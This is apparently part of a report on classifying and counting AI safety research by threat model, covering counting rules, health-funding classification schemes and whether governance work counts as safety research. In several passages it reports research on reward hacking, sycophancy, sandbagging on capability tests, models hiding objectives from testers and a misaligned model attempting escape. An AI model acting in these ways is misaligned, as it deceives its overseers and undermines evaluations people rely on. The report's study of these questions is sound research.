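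Unlearning could help with structural risks if regulators certified models by accepting it as proof that they were safe to release, because all companies could then work to the same standard. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail once someone compresses the model to 4-bit numbers. Developers commonly compress models to make them cheaper to run, so a certificate for the full version might not hold for the version people use. The paper addresses this warning to policymakers as well as practitioners, although its experiments are about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

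The table gives one plausible set of codes for the four cases. The codes are inferences from the published work.

| Study | Motive | What it tested | Further uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Misuse | Misuse | Misalignment, if probes can detect deception; structural risk, if inspectors can rely on them |
| Anthropic's weapons evaluation | Misuse | An ability, with no failure as such | Misalignment; structural risk, through regulation |
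| Irpan and colleagues | Misalignment and misuse | Misuse and misalignment | Structural risk, but only by a stretch |
| Sondej and colleagues | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse | Structural risk, through certification |

Structural risk appears only in the last column. None of these four studies would count as structural work if classified by motive or by test, but all four would if classified generously by use.

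### One method, several tests

A method that works against one threat can fail against another, and only a separate test for each threat will show whether it works. This is a good argument against crediting a study for every risk its method might help with.

Consistency training is a clear example. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of it, including BCT and ACT, on models deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways. The training generally reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, and emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. But sycophancy usually got worse, falling in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

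This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy. The results probably differ because the two teams started with different models. Consistency training extends a model's behavior on plain prompts to other prompts, so it helps only if that behavior is good. Irpan and colleagues warned that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their training examples to avoid this. Africa and Mani worked with models that already had the fault, and they suggest that consistency training tends to remove fragile faults and strengthen stable ones.

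They also proved a result about methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. This selection makes misalignment more common if high-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and less common if they are less likely to be. The effect grows with the number of answers. For example, if a sycophantic model is most confident when it agrees with the user, picking its most confident answer will make it more sycophantic. In their experiments, selection explained only part of the change. Much of the improvement on reward hacking and emergent misalignment came from training the models on their own answers without any selection. So even a developer who knows how a method works may not be able to predict its effect on a new failure.

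Detection is harder when the model itself is trying to avoid it. Kramár and colleagues trained and tested their probes on requests that cybersecurity experts had labelled as harmful or harmless. A model's hidden aims are harder to label. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) argues that without reliable interpretability tools it is very difficult to tell an aligned model from one that only imitates alignment. But researchers need models whose aims they already know to test whether a tool is reliable. They can train models to have a secret aim for this purpose, though such models may not resemble one that developed its aim by accident.

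The acceptable error rate may also differ between threat models. When Kramár and colleagues chose the score at which a probe should raise an alarm, they weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That makes sense for a product with a huge number of users, nearly all of them harmless. But a developer would probably accept many more false alarms to catch a misaligned model that might make one serious attempt to escape. The same probe could then need a different threshold, and a good result at one threshold is weak evidence of a good result at the other.

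Capability evaluations have a similar weakness. A company that tests for misuse wants to know the most a model can do, and it usually assumes that the model is trying. A model that deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", could get a reassuringly low score on a weapons test. The *Evals* page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists nine papers on sandbagging and 11 on whether models recognise, among other things, that they are being tested. Classified by what they test, these papers concern misalignment, but one of their main uses is to show whether misuse evaluations can be trusted.

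The right test for unlearning depends on who might recover the knowledge. Someone with a copy of the model's weights can train it further, as Sondej and colleagues did. A misaligned model would be more likely to work out the missing facts from what it still knows. A regulator would also want to test the compressed versions that companies sell. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that unlearning is more limited as a way to control capabilities than as a way to delete data. One reason may be that a dangerous skill draws on a lot of ordinary knowledge that the model needs for other tasks.

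Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. They define capability control as hard limits on what a model may do, whatever the context. For example, a model must not give detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, even to a user who claims to be a teacher. They say alignment depends on context and on what people prefer, which attackers exploit by presenting harmful requests as educational. They worry that developers who see capability control as a by-product of alignment will concentrate on training and neglect the choice of training data and the safeguards around a finished product.

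Siddiqui and colleagues accept that many methods serve both capability control and alignment, so their argument is about what developers should aim for and check. People classifying research cannot simply file capability control under misuse and alignment under misalignment, because Siddiqui and colleagues want capability control to guard against accidental failures as well as malicious users. Their co-author David Krueger has objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse.

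Some research has one evident threat model. The *Evals* page lists six papers on weapons of mass destruction, which test whether models have dangerous knowledge of biology or chemistry. The usual worry is that a person will make a pathogen with an AI system's help, so most coders would probably choose misuse without much hesitation, although a misaligned AI system could conceivably make one too. Overlap between threat models is a reason to allow more than one code per paper, but some codes still fit a paper better than others.

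Classifying studies by what they tested is the easiest approach to check, because a coder can look at the experiments. It is probably the best basis for claims about how much evidence exists on each risk. It is less suitable for judging how prepared the field is, because a tool built for one threat can save years of work on another.

### How recent maps of the field cope

Arb Research organised some 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, mostly by type of method. The main groups are black-box methods, which work with a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which look inside the model. Evaluations and multi-agent work have their own groups. Many entries include a theory of change, a short account of how the work is supposed to make AI safer. The reviewers also gave their best guess about which of 13 alignment problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from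 a 2023 list by a researcher known as davidad.

An agenda can be linked to more than one problem. The review's *Orthodox Problems* page gives the number of agendas linked to each of 13 problems. The most common problem, with 29 agendas, is that the goals a system learns in training may lead it astray in new situations. The risk that a superintelligent system fools its human supervisors has 26, and the difficulty of specifying human values has 24. The 13 numbers add up to 128, or nearly two problems per agenda.

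The first edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, matched each piece of work to a single cluster. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* noted that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and suggested that the categories or the tree structure itself might be at fault. The 2025 edition is still a tree, but its *Methodology* page explains that people and work can appear in more than one place. For instance, a paper on how language models pass on traits through hidden signals in data appears under emergent misalignment, model psychopathology and tests for hidden messages.

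One agenda can also contain work on different risks. The page on *Pragmatic interpretability* lists only three papers. One audits language models for hidden objectives, which is misalignment research. Another proposes interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over more of what society does. This risk is much closer to structural risk. A coder who assigned the whole agenda a single threat model would misclassify one of these two papers.

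The review is less helpful on misuse, which it officially leaves out, but it does include the weapons evaluations and a large agenda on defences against jailbreaks, with an estimated 100 or more full-time staff. According to the page on *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)*, these defences are meant both to monitor for misuse and to keep models from causing harm. But Arb Research linked the agenda to only two problems, that a superintelligence might fool its supervisors and that it might escape from confinement. None of the 13 problems on the list is about malicious users. Jailbreak defence would therefore count as misalignment work if classified by linked problem, but as both misuse and misalignment work if classified by theory of change. The reviewers put the paper by Irpan and colleagues under general methods for aligning models after their initial training, rather than in this agenda.

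Another label, the target case, records how badly things could go before an agenda's methods stop being useful. The jailbreak defences target the average case, while control research targets the worst case because it assumes that models are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures. Both agendas use monitoring, so this label partly distinguishes tools that can catch a careless user from tools that can catch a model hiding its aims. Few other maps record anything similar.

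All of these labels are the reviewers' own judgements. The reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly all the areas they covered, and they spent about two hours on each entry, though they later asked 50 safety researchers for quick comments. Their links between agendas and problems describe possible uses, since they are based on what an agenda would achieve if it succeeded. The theories of change are closer to motives, but a researcher might describe the purpose of their own project differently. Neither label shows what the experiments tested, so a coder who needs that information has to read the papers.

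A postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI sorted AI safety work by research area in *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*. According to the notes, the categories are "not threat models or model lifecycle stages", and some of them overlap. Jailbreaks come under security, and tests for dangerous capabilities under evaluation and deployment. Interpretability and unlearning share a heading, although unlearning changes a model and interpretability mostly examines it. Multi-agent work is a branch of alignment. AI's effects on society come last and get only a brief mention, because the postdoc considers them less associated with safety.

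Coders could probably apply these headings quite consistently, since a paper's method is easier to see than the harm it would prevent. But they could not tell from the headings whether a paper on monitoring is meant to catch a criminal or a deceptive model. One reader copied the taxonomy into a spreadsheet and added columns for other people to fill in, including one for each topic's theory of change and one for whether academic work on the topic helps reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

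## How to count a study that serves several risks

A paper on unlearning can help against both malicious users and misaligned models, so coders who mark every risk that a study addresses will have more labels than studies. They then need a rule for turning labels into totals. The four rules below can give very different totals for the same collection.

### Four rules and ten studies

Under the primary-category rule, coders assign each study to the one risk they judge most central. Under full counting, a study adds one to the total of every risk it serves. Under fractional counting, coders divide one unit among the study's risks, usually equally, in which case a study that serves k risks adds 1/k to each. Under graded marking, coders mark every risk for every study as a principal objective if it was a main reason for doing the study, a significant objective if it mattered but was not a main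 reason, and otherwise not an objective.

Suppose a collection has ten studies. Four address only misalignment, three address misalignment and misuse, two address misalignment, misuse and structural risk, and one addresses only structural risk. Suppose coders consider misalignment the main concern of all five studies that address more than one risk.

| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risk | Total |
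|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary category | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Full counting | 9 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Equal fractions | 6.17 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 10 (after rounding) |
| Graded marking | 9 principal | 5 significant | 1 principal, 2 significant | 17 marks |

The primary-category rule gives structural risk a share of 10 per cent. That is the correct share of studies mainly about structural risk, but it understates how much research bears on it, because it leaves out two of the three relevant studies. The rule understates misuse even more, giving it a share of zero although half the studies are relevant to it.

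Primary shares also depend on how coders break ties. If they had chosen structural risk for the two studies that serve all three risks, structural risk's share would have been 30 per cent. A risk's primary share can't be lower than the share of studies that serve only that risk, or higher than the share that serve it at all. For misuse, those limits are 0 and 50 per cent. Readers can't work out these limits from the primary categories alone.

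Full counting shows that three of the ten studies, or 30 per cent, have some bearing on structural risk. The percentages for the three risks add up to 170, which looks odd in a chart. Dividing by the 17 assignments instead brings the total to 100 and gives structural risk 3 of 17, or 17.6 per cent. But this is its share of the labels, which readers rarely want to know, and it changes when coders apply other labels more generously. If they added a misuse label to the four studies labelled only as misalignment, structural risk would fall to 3 of 21, or 14.3 per cent, even though the same three studies still addressed it.

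With equal fractions, structural risk gets 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.67 of ten units. This method is useful for estimating how a fixed amount of effort or money is divided, as long as an equal split is roughly right and the studies are of similar size. But the result depends on how finely the codebook divides the other risks. If it splits misuse into cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the two broadest studies serve both, each of those studies has four labels instead of three, and structural risk drops to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5. The full count stays at three studies out of ten.

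Graded marking separates the one study that is mainly about structural risk from the two where it is a secondary concern. Combining them into a single total requires choosing a weight, w, for each secondary concern, which gives structural risk a total of 1 + 2w. A weight of zero gives 1, as under the primary-category rule, a weight of one half gives 2, and a weight of one gives 3, as under full counting. No weight is correct for every purpose, so anyone who publishes a weighted count should state the weight.

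### Health research and climate aid

Funders of medical research have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI safety researchers have. UKRI's *Health research* explains that before 2004, British organisations could each say how much they spent on cancer research, but they used different definitions, methods and time periods. They got a shared scheme, the Health Research Classification System, in 2004.

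The scheme classifies each award by health category and by type of research. According to the Medical Research Council, an award can have up to five of 21 health categories, which cover diseases and areas of health. It also gets activity codes, which range from basic biology to health services. There are 48 of these, and most awards have one or two. A trial of a drug for people with both diabetes and heart disease might therefore have two health categories and one activity code. Because the two lists are separate, coders never have to choose between "diabetes" and "treatment evaluation". Some maps of AI safety put risks and methods in the same list, so people using them have to choose between a risk and a method.

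When a project has several health categories, analysts can divide it equally among them. *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme* (2021), an evaluation of a British medical research programme, counted a project with four categories as 25 per cent in each, regardless of how relevant each category was. The shares then add up to the real total. But a project mostly about stroke and slightly about dementia would count as half stroke and half dementia, which looks more precise than it is.

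The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023) applied the scheme to more than 23,500 projects from 173 organisations. Almost a fifth of the spending was on cancer, and a quarter was on research of "generic health relevance", which applies to all conditions or has no specific disease focus. AI safety could use a similar category for work such as interpretability research with no particular threat in mind. Coders would then not have to guess at a risk or mark all of them. But they would need to be strict about which studies they put there. In the example above, moving the two studies that serve all three risks into a general category would leave structural risk with one study under every rule.

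The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses full counting, which means it counts all of a project's funding in every category where the project appears. Software assigns the categories by comparing project descriptions with lists of terms for each one. NIH gives the example of an imaginary project on depression in older men with diabetes, which could belong to depression, ageing, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million, it would add $4 million to the four categories combined. If the funding were split equally, each category would get $250,000.

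NIH defends this by saying that leaving the project out of any of the four would make that category's list incomplete, and that it has no accurate and uniform way to divide the cost. That seems reasonable for a patient group that wants to know how much research involves its disease, but the figures are much less useful for seeing how NIH divides its budget. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) lists 332 categories and warns that they are not mutually exclusive and do not add up to 100 per cent of NIH-funded research. Some categories are entirely contained in others, as breast cancer is in cancer, and some projects fit no category.

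Even with full counting, NIH includes basic research in a category only when the connection is direct and close. Work on the blood-brain barrier, for instance, affects drug delivery, cancer treatment and infections, but it might not appear in every category whose treatments rely on knowledge of the barrier. People who classify AI safety research could apply the same limit when deciding which risks a study serves.

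NIH has had trouble with overly broad categories. Its staff used to code women's health research by hand, and they included clinical trials with female participants and studies of conditions that mostly affect women, even when the work did not focus on women's health. NIH (2025) acknowledged that this had overcounted some projects, and the agency switched to software with a revised definition. Actual funding did not change, but the old and new figures were not comparable, so NIH stopped publishing the old ones in its main table.

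A year later, NIH (2026) changed its method again to reduce double counting across certain funding sources, and warned that some of the resulting drops in reported funding were not real cuts. This time, it recalculated the figures for the two previous years wherever the change altered them by at least 2 per cent. Anyone revising a codebook for AI safety could recalculate earlier figures too. Otherwise, readers might mistake the effect of a new definition of structural risk for a sudden loss of interest in it.

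Graded marking is common in foreign aid. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has donor governments grade their projects with the Rio markers, which cover climate mitigation, climate adaptation, biodiversity and desertification. A project scores 2 on a marker if the marker's aim is a principal objective of the project, 1 if it is a significant one, and 0 if the donor did not target it. An aim is principal if the donor would not have undertaken the project without it. A road built to withstand floods might score 1 for adaptation, because the donor would have built a road anyway.

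The markers record aims, not amounts of money, so a government reporting its climate aid must decide how much of a "significant" project to count, and governments have chosen differently. If one counts 40 per cent of a $10 million road and another counts all of it, they will report $4 million and $10 million for the same road. Critics have also long accused donors of over-reporting. Donors grade their own projects and have promised to spend more on the climate, so they have a reason to grade them generously. A funder that asked AI safety researchers to tick the risks their projects address would probably get over-reporting too, especially if some risks were easier to get money for.

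### Two reviews that code risk and method separately

Two reviews of AI research separate risks from methods, much as the British health scheme separates diseases from activities. For the earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by looking for work related to 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not clearly motivated, at least in part, by a need for safe AI, or whose results applied only to one narrow field. They read the remaining 383 in full and grouped them by risk and by method.

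They found eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails on corrupted images. A lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing inside a model, was second, and badly specified systems were third. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that tamper with their own rewards and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. The most common methods were algorithms tested on data, followed by simulations of agents and then by frameworks for analysis, such as benchmarks. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

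Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety covers far more than existential risk and continues a long tradition of engineering safety. Their data support the first claim, at least for peer-reviewed work. The ranking of risks is less certain, since a search for "robust" is bound to find many papers on noisy data, and they acknowledge that the search missed most preprints and all forum posts. They also admit that they introduced some bias by labelling the papers themselves, but they think it had minimal effect on their overall conclusions.

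Most of the eight types describe how a system goes wrong but don't specify who or what would cause harm. An adversarial attack, for instance, may come from a criminal or from a researcher who wants to make a model more robust. None of the types corresponds to structural risk, and multi-agent learning is listed as a method, under simulation. Separating risk from method therefore produces a count by threat model only if the listed risks are themselves threat models.

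The later review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), has a much longer list. It compared research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. The March 2026 version covered 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and a revision raised the total to 3,555. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers came from the earlier review, 35 laboratories and other organisations, and some individual researchers.

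One of the two authors read each title and abstract and chose up to three risks and up to three remedies, and nobody checked these labels independently. The options were 56 risks and 70 remedies for safety, and 60 risks and 79 remedies for ethics. The papers and the categories appeared in random order, so that fatigue or habit would not favour some labels over others.

The ethics papers were mostly about discrimination. Bias in automated decisions had 843 labels, and the next most common risk, a lack of good ways to measure fairness, had 319. Safety papers were spread more evenly across topics. Their most common risk was poor modelling choices, with 282 labels, and their most common remedy was getting models to cope with unfamiliar data, with 217. Both fields covered interpretability, flawed benchmarks and weak governance, but often approached them differently. For example, ethics papers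 on explanations focused more on people affected by automated decisions, while safety papers focused more on understanding and controlling models.

The safety papers have 3,507 risk labels, about two per paper. Goal conflicts between agents and miscoordination account for 66 labels each, and collusion for six. Because one paper can have several labels, these 138 labels could come from as few as 66 papers or as many as 138. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed goal conflicts and miscoordination under a broader heading for systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, and collusion under a lack of monitoring. Anyone who treated the first heading as misalignment would count most of the multi-agent work as misalignment research. The label "Accumulative systemic risks", probably the closest to structural risk, appears 114 times and is also under lack of monitoring.

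The revised version shows why it helps to record risks and remedies separately. In it, 163 papers engage with the other field or combine ideas from both. Between 42 and 50 per cent of these, depending on the kind of engagement, had a label for discrimination as a risk, compared with 35 per cent of the remaining papers. But only 18 to 25 per cent had a label for fairness methods, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The individual differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the pattern is real, papers that connect the two fields more often mention discrimination as a harm but less often contribute a method against it. Their apparent focus on discrimination, relative to other papers, would then depend on whether risks or methods were counted.

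A language model also recorded the stance each of the same 163 papers took towards the risks and remedies central to its argument. A paper endorses a risk if it treats the risk as real and serious, and contests it if it argues that the risk is exaggerated, misframed or a distraction. It can also qualify the risk, which means taking a mixed or conditional view, or just describe it. Of the 1,254 judgements, 71 per cent were endorsements and 26 per cent were qualifications. Descriptions and contestations made up about 1.4 per cent each.

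If a count doesn't record each paper's stance, a paper arguing that fears of an AI arms race are overblown would add to the total for structural risk. The low share of contested claims suggests that such papers rarely distort a count by much. But these 163 papers are unusual, and nobody checked the model's judgements against a human's, so the share could differ elsewhere. The larger group of qualified claims may also matter. A paper that finds a safeguard works only under certain conditions is still research on that safeguard, but a reader who wants to know how well protected we are would not want to count it as a success.

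The language model also sorted what the papers discussed into 15 themes. The rarest theme, whether systems that are safe on their own are also safe together, came up in only six papers. Race incentives came up in about 14 to 16 per cent of papers in each group. These figures show how different the results for structural and multi-agent risk can be when a codebook separates them, though they do not measure neglect across the whole field.

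### Whether extra labels make a count less reliable

Each extra label gives coders another chance to disagree about a study, but it need not lower their agreement on any one risk. Suppose two coders answer three yes-or-no questions about each study, one for each risk, and agree 90 per cent of the time on each question. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three answers for only about 73 per cent of studies (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But the total for structural risk depends only on the answers to one question, and agreement on that question is still 90 per cent. For a rare category, kappa would be worth reporting too.

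Requiring a single label can itself cause disagreement. If two coders agreed on which risks each of the ten studies serves, but chose the most central risk at random, they would give the same label to the five studies that serve one risk. On average, they would also match on half of the three studies that serve two risks and a third of the two that serve all three. That makes 5 + 1.5 + 0.67 = 7.17 agreements out of ten, although the coders don't disagree about what the studies do. Actual coders would do better than chance, and a tie-breaking rule such as "choose the risk that the experiments test" would help. Still, low agreement on primary categories may only mean that the studies have no single main risk.

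There is little direct evidence on how the number of labels affects agreement. *Bridging the Gap* provides none, because only one person assigned the risk labels, but it does provide some evidence on grading. A language model scored papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with the other field, and on how far they brought the two fields together. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared its scores with human judgements on 272 papers, kappa was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. Both are lower than Silva's kappa for sorting papers into classes. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but grades may well be harder to apply consistently than simple categories. Coders could first decide which risks a study serves, then choose the principal one, and report their agreement on each step separately.

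The other part of the objection is that extra labels inflate totals. Full counting turns ten studies into 17 assignments, which misleads only readers who mistake assignments for studies. MRC has a similar problem when several grants are said to have contributed to the same publication. It credits each grant, so it counts several thousand publications more than once, and then removes the duplicates before reporting totals for all its research. A count of safety research can likewise give the number of distinct studies next to the number of labels.

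Careless or generous labelling is harder to correct, because arithmetic cannot remove an unwarranted label. A limit of three labels, as in *Bridging the Gap*, keeps totals down but would cut one risk from a study that served four. A better safeguard is to require evidence for each label, such as an experiment that tests the risk or a passage in the paper explaining how the work would reduce it. This takes longer than choosing one category from an abstract, and may be impractical for every paper in a very large collection.

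If coders have the resources, it is safer to record every risk a study addresses and mark the principal one, because other people can then apply whichever counting rule suits their question. They can't do this if only the primary category is recorded.

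## Whether governance research counts as safety research

If structural risk comes from incentives, many of its remedies will be laws, agreements and institutions. Researchers who study these usually call their field AI governance or AI policy, which some published counts of safety research include and others leave out. This choice can greatly change the measured amount of structural work, even when coders agree on what each study is about.

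### How published schemes draw the line

In their 2020 count, Juric and colleagues treated AI policy as one of three branches of AI safety, alongside technical safety and AI ethics. They described policy research as the study of how legal and governance systems should deal with AI, within and between countries. They found hardly any policy research from before 2018 and strong growth in the next two years. Although they ranked journals for the other two branches, they found too little policy research to do the same for it. They also complained that many papers discussed governance but very few suggested a concrete policy.

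*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also counts governance and strategy as safety, although only 34 of its 2,328 safety papers fall under those two headings. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, instead puts technical methods and benchmarks under governance. Removing every paper labelled "governance" from a collection would therefore remove some technical work too.

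ETO takes a position in between. It defines safety research as work on getting AI systems to do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, with "minimal adverse side effects". A system that behaves well in the laboratory may encounter different data or malicious users once people rely on it. The definition covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and monitoring, along with "contextual interventions" that may affect how a system performs, including user training and some governance measures.

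ETO is less likely to count public-policy research as safety research because it generally studies how to give other people an incentive to build safer systems, rather than how to build them. For example, a study of whether trained operators prevent crashes in self-driving cars would probably qualify as a contextual intervention, but a study of whether stricter liability would make companies train their operators probably would not.

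ETO also ordinarily leaves out research agendas and studies of the safety field itself, so it would exclude the paper by Juric and colleagues. It lists systems that coordinate with humans or "other non-AI agents" among its included topics, but not AI systems that coordinate with each other. The list isn't exhaustive, so coders would have to decide whether to include much of the work on multi-agent risk.

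### How ETO applies its definition

The literature was too large for anyone to read in full, so ETO trained a classifier, which its *Documentation* describes. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might be about safety and labelled each one relevant or not. They wrote 83 rules of thumb, most of them based on keywords or publication dates, and used them to provisionally label a larger set that included 15,000 articles nobody had read. They then trained a statistical model on the provisional labels and tested it on hand-labelled articles.

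The classifier's precision was 73.1 per cent, which means that about 27 of every 100 articles it marked as safety research were not, in the staff's judgement. Its recall was 79.8 per cent, so it missed about 20 of every 100 that were. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a total:

articles marked / true safety articles = recall / precision = 0.798 / 0.731 ≈ 1.09

A total would therefore be only about 9 per cent too high, although more than a quarter of the articles in it would be wrongly included. This assumes that the rest of the literature resembles the test articles. ETO picked many of the hand-labelled articles from places where safety research was likely to appear, so false positives may be more common elsewhere.

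Human labellers disagreed about as often as the classifier erred. Other CSET researchers labelled 256 of the articles independently, and the two sets of labels matched 75 per cent of the time. If each side had marked half the articles as safety research, kappa would be 0.50, and it would be lower if safety articles were a minority. These figures cover safety research as a whole, so they don't show how well the classifier handles policy articles, which take the most judgement to classify under the definition.

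ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used this method to count about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO calls its definition broad by design. It is broad for technical topics, since it includes bias and explainability in ordinary systems, but much narrower for policy. Readers might assume from the large total that it covers both equally well.

### The case for each boundary

The narrow boundary separates work on AI systems from work on the people who build them. A coder can leave out a study if its success would change nothing in an AI system. Some such rule is necessary because almost any research could affect AI safety indirectly. ETO gives the example of an article arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than an ethics of duty. Developers might read it and design their systems differently, but the connection is too remote for the article to count. An article on specific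 methods for making systems follow utilitarian values would count.

A narrow boundary also suits a company deciding what its engineers should work on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves structural risks out of scope because they often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily provide. But it also says that technical solutions are only half of what is needed, and that the industry needs shared standards to keep competition from eroding safety. So a developer can leave governance out of a technical plan and still think that safety depends on it.

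Those who count governance research as safety research argue that a safe method prevents no harm if nobody uses it, and that institutions have a lot of influence over whether companies do. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with software-controlled machinery for decades. Its engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the operators, the managers and the rules they work under. In Dobbe's view, nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because whether it causes harm depends on how and where people use it.

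The Tempe crash fits this account well, since the NTSB addressed most of its recommendations to regulators and their association. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies and calls for auditors to examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. An auditor who carefully tests only one component can still misjudge the company, for instance because unreleased models can also cause harm.

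Dobbe's account of how accidents happen is persuasive, but it doesn't help coders much. If every institution that affects an AI system is part of its safety, then research on hospital management or employment law could qualify. Dobbe also connects AI safety with climate change and threats to democracy. A boundary this wide needs a test of relevance. A reasonable test would require a study to name a harm from AI and explain how an institution could reduce it. This would include a study of liability law for self-driving cars but exclude a general study of how courts work.

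### Whether governance has to wait for technical research

Technical and governance research can also support each other, which makes them harder to separate. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) argued that technical research can reduce existential risk mainly by helping with what he calls governance demands. These are social and political pressures on AI technology to bring about or avoid large effects on society, such as the demands that AI be fair and that it not lead to human extinction.

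Critch wants researchers to anticipate the demands that will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions early. Published solutions make the demands more legitimate, because legislators and professional bodies rarely impose a requirement that looks technically impossible. A company can keep calling a demand unreasonable if the necessary method is ten years away, but that claim is harder to defend once the method exists. Companies can also use the method to comply once the demand becomes law. Critch warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

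He saw research on fairness and interpretability as a response to existing demands, and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as preparation for a later one. His concern extended beyond aligning one system with one person. In a comment on the post, he wrote that he considered existential catastrophe more likely to come from other problems than from individual misaligned systems, and that "structural risk" was a helpful name for those problems. On his view, then, a paper on interpretability can be work on structural risk even if it never mentions policy.

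Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, commented on Critch's post that he liked the principle but reached different conclusions about which research it favours. A company that wants to sell diagnostic equipment, with or without AI, has to document every step of development and quality assurance. The regulator can audit these records and block the product if the process was not good enough. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same rules on companies that build powerful AI for the public, and that this would require no new technology.

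Politicians who want more oversight would therefore not have to wait for progress in interpretability, fairness or accountability, and Holtman gave these fields lower priority for existential safety. He gave higher priority to problems that have no low-tech solution, such as corrigibility (designing a system so that people can correct it). He expected the best results from combining AI-specific methods with ordinary procedures that people carry out.

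Recent work on auditing suggests that Holtman is right about basic oversight and Critch about the more ambitious kind. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and recommend the first as a starting point for the most capable AI systems generally. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings. The top two levels are not yet feasible, for organisational as well as technical reasons. A paper trail like the one Holtman describes could support an audit at the lower levels but would not be enough for the highest.

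Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a similar argument about tests of models. They say that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence, for example, that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can't provide this, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. They examined seven laws and other governance documents in detail and found that independent evaluators, with the access they usually get, couldn't fully check the claims in any of them. This finding depends partly on their judgement of what access each document assumes.

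The obstacle they describe is sometimes a lack of access rather than a missing method. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. The experimenters could read the model's internal activations, but current rules don't give outside evaluators that access. In a case like this, a new law or contract might achieve more than another technical paper, a conclusion closer to Holtman's position.

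Seth and Sankarapu's evidence also raises a problem for Critch. If they read the laws correctly, governments made some demands before anyone knew how to check whether companies had met them. Demands may be easier to pass into law when nobody has to enforce them. California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have required outside safety assessments and introduced civil penalties. Its successor, SB-53, still addressed catastrophic risk but relied on disclosure and incident reporting instead. According to Seth and Sankarapu, industry welcomed the change because it allowed more flexibility, so the episode doesn't show that technical feasibility was the deciding factor.

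In a reply to Critch, Rohin Shah argued that ordinary alignment methods can fulfil many governance demands. For example, if the public demands that chatbots never deceive people into thinking they are human, developers need to specify that behaviour in training and make sure it holds in new situations. This is plausible, but anyone who classified all such work as governance research would have to include much of technical safety.

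Paul Christiano thought that improving institutions before AI transforms them was among the most important things anyone could do. He expected most of this work would not look like AI research and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. If he is right, counts based on machine-learning conferences will miss most of it. Daniel Filan objected that some governance demands are unjust, such as rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. A coder can avoid that dispute by recording what a study tries to change, without judging whether the change would be good.

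### Technical AI governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support effective AI governance. Such work can identify where a government needs to intervene, help it choose between policies, or make a policy easier to enforce. For example, better ways to test a model without seeing inside it would help outside auditors check whether a company has followed the rules.

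Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by action and target. The six actions are assessment, access, verification, security, turning policy goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the AI industry as a whole. The four targets are data, computing hardware, models and deployment. For example, checking what a company trained its model on is verification applied to data, and preventing the theft of a model is security applied to models.

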